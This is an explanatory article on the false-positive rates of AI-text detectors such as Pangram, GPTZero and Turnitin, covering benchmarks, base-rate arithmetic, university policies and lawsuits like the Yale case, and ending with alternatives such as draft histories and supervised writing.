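Pangram labelled none of the reviews written and edited without AI as "AI", and GPTZero labelled 1% of them that way. These figures may understate the false-positive rates, because the old reviews are public and the detectors' developers may have trained on them.

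The 3% rates are far below those for the rewritten abstracts. Saha and colleagues gave stricter editing instructions and counted only the "AI" label as a flag, while Karr and colleagues counted any score of at least 0.5. If "mixed" labels also count as flags, Pangram flagged about a quarter of the polished reviews and GPTZero almost 90%.

False positive rates also varied with the editing model. Pangram labelled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as "AI", but 5.5% of those polished by Qwen-3-30B, an open model. For GPTZero the figures were 1.3% and 9.2%. When the prompt included the paper under review or left out the instruction to preserve content, the models sometimes added new points, and Pangram labelled around 20% of such reviews "AI". Of the forms of editing tested, only Grammarly-style corrections did not produce a comparable false positive rate. Disguising polished reviews with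 a commercial rewriting tool raised the share that GPTZero labelled "AI" to 66%.

Saha and colleagues conclude that conferences cannot currently enforce rules that allow AI only for polishing. They note that NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, had over 75,000 reviews in 2025, so a 3% error rate could mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. That figure assumes every reviewer uses AI to polish their reviews. If one in five did, there would be about 450 wrongful accusations.

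### Disagreement between detectors

Two detectors that both do well on clear cases can still disagree about many individual texts. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) used Pangram to label about 186,500 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025. Some of the researchers work for Pangram. As a check, the team ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled "human" and 500 it had labelled "AI".

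GPTZero and Pangram agreed on 88.2% of the articles. GPTZero matched Pangram on 98% of the articles Pangram labeled human but only 78% of those it labeled AI, and Russell and colleagues suggest that the detectors treat mixed text differently. Nobody knew who had actually written the articles, and both detectors could make the same mistake, so the test measures consistency rather than accuracy.

Disagreement would matter more in the full collection, where Pangram labelled 91% of articles "human" and only 5% "AI". If the same agreement rates held there, leaving aside the articles Pangram labelled "mixed", GPTZero would flag only a small share of the "human" articles. But because there are so many "human" articles, that small share would make up about a quarter of everything GPTZero flagged.

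Agreement was weaker on the abstracts that Karr and colleagues tested, most of which were AI rewrites. Cohen's kappa was 0.76 for the newspaper articles and between 0.50 and 0.54 for the abstracts. A kappa of 0 means that two raters agree no more often than by chance, and 1 means that they always agree.

### The Chicago Booth benchmark

The choice of score can also change how detectors rank. In August 2025, Jabarian and Imas of the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business published a widely cited comparison of detectors, *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and had four models write a counterpart to each. The passages were news articles, blogs, résumés, novel excerpts, and reviews of products and restaurants.

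The table shows the results at a threshold of 0.5. The range in the last column covers the four models.

| Detector | Human passages flagged | AI passages missed |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.00% | 1.3–2.7% |
| Originality.ai | 0.11% | 2.7–37.3% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3–2.9% |

An older open detector, trained on GPT-2 output, flagged 95% of the human passages at the same threshold. Errors were more common on passages under 50 words, where the false positive rate reached 3.3% for GPTZero and 2.5% for Pangram in some genres.

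Jabarian and Imas also tuned a separate threshold for each detector and genre on the same passages they used to measure the errors. For Pangram, the best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A user could not know these values in advance, so the error rates from that part of the paper are best cases.

The paper's main conclusion is that only Pangram could keep false positives at or below 0.5% and still detect AI text well. Under that limit, GPTZero missed every AI passage. Its scores were bunched at the extremes, and about 0.7% of the human passages scored as high as the AI text, so any threshold that cleared those human passages also cleared the AI ones. With the limit raised to 1%, however, GPTZero missed at most 2.9% of the AI passages.

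GPTZero objected that the researchers had averaged its AI probabilities for individual sentences when they should have used its probabilities for the whole document. The paper's appendix confirms that they used the sentence average. The objection is fair, because that average is not the probability that a machine wrote the document.

In the company's own re-run, which used the label each detector gave to the whole document, GPTZero and Pangram each flagged one human passage. GPTZero caught 99.3% of the AI passages and Pangram 98.9%. But the company also used a version of GPTZero from December 2025, months after the benchmark came out, and apparently compared it with Pangram's original results. It also counted "mixed" and "lightly edited" as AI. The re-run therefore does not show how much of GPTZero's improvement came from the corrected scoring rather than the newer version.

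Neither set of results provides much evidence about how often detectors flag schoolwork. The benchmark contains no student essays, and half of its human passages are excerpts from novels published before 2000.

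## Use of detectors in schools and universities

When a detector flags an essay, a teacher needs to know how likely it is that the student used AI. This depends on the share of essays that are AI-written as well as on the detector's false positive rate.

### What a flag means

Suppose students hand in 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, and the detector catches 90 of those. The table shows how many of its flags would be wrong at three false positive rates.

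| False positive rate | Human essays flagged | AI essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 1 | 90 | 1% |
| 1% | 9 | 90 | 9% |
| 61% | 549 | 90 | 86% |

GPTZero's rate of wrongly flagging human writing was near the low end on admissions essays written before ChatGPT, while seven detectors averaged 61% on TOEFL essays in a 2023 study. If 100 of 1,000 essays were written by AI, a detector with the error rates OpenAI reported for its withdrawn classifier would flag 26 of the AI essays and 81 of the human ones, so about three quarters of its flags would be wrong.

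How often a detector's flags are wrong also depends on the share of essays that are AI-written. If 10 of 1,000 essays were AI-written, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate would flag 9 AI essays and about 10 human ones. If 500 were AI-written, it would flag 450 AI essays and 5 human ones.

Teachers rarely know what share of the essays they receive was written by AI. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a 2026 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a UK think tank, in which 12% of undergraduates said they put AI-generated text straight into their submissions, up from 3% in 2024. That figure counts students rather than essays, and it relies on students admitting what they did. In the same survey, 94% said they used generative AI in some way for assessed work, so essays with some AI help are probably far more common than essays written entirely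 by a chatbot.

### False flags over a whole degree

A small error rate adds up over many essays. If a detector has a false positive rate of 0.2% and its errors are independent, a student who submits 40 essays has a 7.7% chance (1 − 0.998⁴⁰) of at least one false flag. At a rate of 1% the chance is 33%, and at the 0.03% that GPTZero advertises it is 1.2%.

A detector's errors may not be independent, because whatever causes it to wrongly flag one of a student's essays may also cause it to flag the next. If 10,000 honest students each submit 40 essays, a false positive rate of 0.2% will produce about 800 false flags. If the errors are independent, those flags will fall on about 770 students. But the same average rate could arise if 2% of students write in a style that the detector flags 10% of the time, and the other students are never flagged. All 800 flags would then fall on about 200 students,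 an average of four each. A student with four flags looks like a habitual cheat, but the later flags add little evidence if the same writing style caused them all.

In 2023, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 of the 91 TOEFL essays. If their errors had been independent, with the same average rate, all seven would have agreed on about three at most. The errors clearly clustered on certain essays, so a second detector may be a poor check on the first. By contrast, false flags on the later admissions essays seemed to be spread across applicants.

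Karr and colleagues found that abstracts with more long words and academic vocabulary tended to get higher AI scores, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.35. This is a possible cause of clustering in academic prose. However, they calculated the correlations on original abstracts and AI rewrites together, so the pattern may partly reflect the words that AI adds.

### Vanderbilt and Turnitin

Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities already used, added an AI detector in spring 2023 and reported a false positive rate of about 1%. Vanderbilt University had put about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in 2022, and calculated that, at a 1% rate, the detector would have wrongly flagged about 750 of them. The university judged the detector too unreliable for assessment and switched it off in August 2023. Cambridge and several other British universities had opted out that April.

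Vanderbilt's estimate of false flags among its 75,000 papers from 2022 was reasonable, since hardly any student could have used ChatGPT that year. But it relied on the error rate Turnitin reported rather than a test of the detector on Vanderbilt papers. At the 0.1–0.3% rate that GPTZero later achieved on admissions essays, the same papers would have produced 75 to 225 false flags. That is still a lot of students to investigate, although a flag leads to an accusation only if an instructor acts on it.

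### The Yale lawsuit and other court cases

In spring 2024, 72 students in Yale's executive MBA programme took a final exam that allowed books but banned the internet and AI tools. A teaching assistant suspected one of them, Thierry Rignol, partly because his exam was unusually long. One of the professors then ran it through GPTZero, which rated AI use as likely in several answers.

The teaching team had other grounds too, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026). One answer overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's answer to the same question. Rignol did relatively badly on the question where AI tools were least helpful. The team also doubted that anyone could write such a long and polished exam in four hours, but they did not test this.

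Some of this evidence overlaps, because long, formal, well-organised prose could have made the teaching assistant suspicious, raised the GPTZero score and resembled a ChatGPT answer, whoever wrote it. The poor result on one question is harder to explain by style, but students do badly on single questions for many reasons.

Rignol, who is French, argues that GPTZero is biased against non-native English speakers. The TOEFL study tested the March 2023 version, and GPTZero had replaced that design before he sat his exam. He also ran writing by Yale's president through GPTZero to show that it was unreliable. A few chosen texts can show that false positives happen, but not how often.

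Yale initially suspended Rignol for a year for "not being forthcoming", rather than for using AI, the Yale Daily News reported. Officials had asked him several times for the Word file behind his PDF, but he did not explain that he had written the exam in Apple Pages until a hearing in November 2024. He sent the Pages file an hour later, but the honor committee still found him liable. It later decided that he had broken the exam rules and gave him an F.

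Rignol sued in February 2025, alleging that Yale pressured him to confess and denied him a proper chance to defend himself (Crowell & Moring, *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia*). In May a federal judge refused to reinstate him while the case continued, finding that reinstatement would not clear his name or prevent the harm to his reputation (Mealey's, *Judge Won’t Enjoin Suspension In Yale Student AI Cheating Case*, 2025). In November the court paused the exchange of evidence while it considered Yale's request to dismiss the case (Steele, *Yale Wins Discovery Pause In Student's AI Cheating Suit*, 2025). By August 2026 the case had grown to 13 counts and 125 docket entries and was still far from trial.

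Courts elsewhere have reached different results. In January 2026 a New York state court rejected Adelphi University's finding against a first-year student whose essay had received an AI score of 100% from Turnitin, according to the law firm Steptoe. Two other detectors had classified the essay as human-written. The judge called the decision "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered the university to clear the student's record, according to GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026). A month later the Minnesota Court of Appeals upheld the expulsion of a PhD student whom the University of Minnesota had accused based on GPTZero and professors' judgment.

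GradPilot counted six such US lawsuits as of June 2026 and found no ruling that a detector was unlawful. According to GradPilot, students win when a university ignores evidence in their favour or denies them a fair appeal, and lose when it follows a proper process. GradPilot sells help with student essays, so it has an interest in the subject, and one clear student victory is too few to establish a pattern. The rulings provide little evidence of how accurate detectors are.

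### Research and advice in 2026

On 17 October 2026 the journal *Discover Education* published a review of 90 studies from 2020 to 2026. According to MercoPress' *New Research Raises Questions About the Accuracy of AI Detection Tools* (2026), the review found that detectors sometimes flagged human-written assignments, language differences affected the results, and detectors varied considerably. Companies withdrew or rebuilt detectors during those years, so some of the variation must come from programs that nobody uses any more.

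MercoPress, whose article links to a detector company, also describes two newer experiments. In a February 2026 test on 192 texts, Originality.ai was 69% accurate and Turnitin 61%. Both did badly on the texts that mixed human and AI writing, so these figures do not measure how often either detector flags a wholly human essay. An October 2026 conference paper reports a test of 13 detectors on 135,389 pairs of academic documents, each a manuscript before and after professional English-language editing. After editing, some detectors gave higher AI scores and others gave lower ones. A student who gets help with their English could therefore look more or less suspicious depending on which detector the university uses.

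Universities generally advise that a detector score is not enough to prove misconduct. Michigan State University allows staff to treat detector results as "potential indicators" but not as the only basis for a finding. A Boise State University committee went further in *AI Detection Tools in Higher Education* (2026), concluding that detectors add too little value to justify adopting them or using their output as evidence. The University of Kentucky warns that detectors' accuracy changes as companies release and update language models, often within a single semester. An error rate measured in September may therefore be outdated by the exams.

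Turnitin also advises teachers not to rely on its score alone, and it hides exact scores between 1% and 19% because low scores are more likely to mislead. The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against exaggerated advertising of detectors. GradPilot reports that the company Workado claimed 98% accuracy for a detector that the commission put at about 53%, and that the commission's final order in August 2025 barred the unsupported claims.

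### The case for and against using detectors

Supporters of detectors can point to low false positive rates in some recent tests. Do, who runs an education-technology company and is mostly critical of detectors, cites a study that found no false positives among 160 genuine student assignments. With a sample that small, the true rate could still be nearly 2%.

Teachers without a detector will still suspect some students of using AI, and their guesses may be less accurate than a detector's. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays each on a scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI". The officers reached an AUROC of 0.70, and GPTZero labelled as AI 68% of the essays they thought were more likely AI.

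Nobody knew for certain who had written the essays, and the researchers appear to have used GPTZero's labels as the correct answers. The test therefore measures how far the officers agreed with GPTZero and doesn't prove that GPTZero is more accurate than they are. But GPTZero flagged very few essays from before ChatGPT, so most of the essays it labelled as AI were probably written by AI. If so, the officers' suspicions were wrong fairly often.

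The officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected of AI use, even after the researchers adjusted for essay quality and GPTZero's label. The programme did not screen applications with a detector, so an applicant could lose marks because of a reader's suspicion and never find out, without the chance to respond that a formal accusation gives a student.

Another argument for detectors is that unchecked AI use is unfair to honest students. Isley and colleagues found that the quality of admissions essays rose after ChatGPT appeared, mainly in grammar, style and clarity. However, applicants who submitted AI-written essays did not gain an overall advantage. Each such essay was associated with a 1.5-percentage-point lower chance of admission, after adjustment for other differences between applicants. Teachers marking coursework might be less suspicious than admissions readers, so this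 result may not apply to grades.

In Karr and colleagues' tests, GPTZero and Pangram flagged many abstracts that AI had only reworded, but missed nearly all AI text that a commercial "humanizer" had disguised. A student who openly uses AI to improve their own draft may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who has a chatbot write the essay and then pays to disguise it.

Critics mainly question what a score can prove about one student. *Heads we win, tails you lose* (2026) argues that detection scores do not meet the balance of probabilities, the standard under which a claim must be more likely true than false. This claim is too strong mathematically, since 91% of the flags in the first example were correct with a 1% false positive rate. But that figure describes the whole batch of essays. To apply it to one student, a university would need to know how common AI use is in the course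 and how often the detector flags people who write like that student, and it usually knows neither.

An AI detector's score is hard for a student to dispute. A plagiarism checker shows the source that the student allegedly copied, so the student can compare the two passages. An AI detector has no source to show, and the workings of commercial detectors such as GPTZero are secret. An innocent student has to prove that they did not use a chatbot, and the finished essay is not enough to prove this.

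*Heads we win, tails you lose* argues that looking for typical AI phrases, running more detectors or comparing the essay with the student's past work introduces confirmation bias rather than independent evidence. In a pending lawsuit against the University of Michigan, for example, a student alleges that an instructor gave an AI the student's own outline and treated the output's similarity to the student's essay as proof of AI use. Two essays from the same outline will be similar whoever writes them. Comparison with past work is more useful because it can also clear a student who has always written in the style that the detector flagged.

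### Alternatives to detection

Students accused of using AI can use draft histories as evidence that they wrote their work. In 2023 a student at the University of California, Davis, used the edit history of his Google document to clear himself after GPTZero flagged his work. Since 2024 GPTZero has offered its own tracking software, which records pasted text and the time spent editing. According to the Kentucky guidance, people have proposed such tracking as a less harmful alternative to detectors.

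A draft history does not prove that a student wrote the work, because the student could have retyped a chatbot's answer by hand. Students who did write their own work may have no history to show, since people write in different programs and do not always keep drafts. In the Yale case, confusion over a file led to a suspension before the committee had ruled on the use of AI. A university that wants draft histories should ask for them when it sets the assignment, so that students know what to save. It also has to decide how closely it is willing to monitor students while they write.

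Karr and colleagues, like Do, recommend asking students to explain their work. A 15-minute conversation about each of the 1,000 essays in the first example would take 250 hours of staff time, while questioning only the students behind the 99 flags would take about 25. Questioning also tests whether a student understands the essay, which is different from whether they wrote it. Someone who has studied a chatbot's essay carefully may do well, and an honest student who is nervous or speaking a second language may do badly. Karr and colleagues did not test how often such conversations lead to the wrong conclusion.

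Supervised writing avoids most of these problems because the teacher can control which tools students use. Yale's exam had a time limit, but students timed themselves and wrote on their own computers, so the ban on AI depended largely on trust. The organisers of the LSAT, the US law school admission test, are ending remote testing because of similar concerns about cheating. But a few hours of writing in an exam room cannot replace a long research paper, and time pressure is harder on people writing in a second language. Teachers could base most of the grade on supervised work and keep longer essays for practice and feedback, so that students would gain less by cheating on them.
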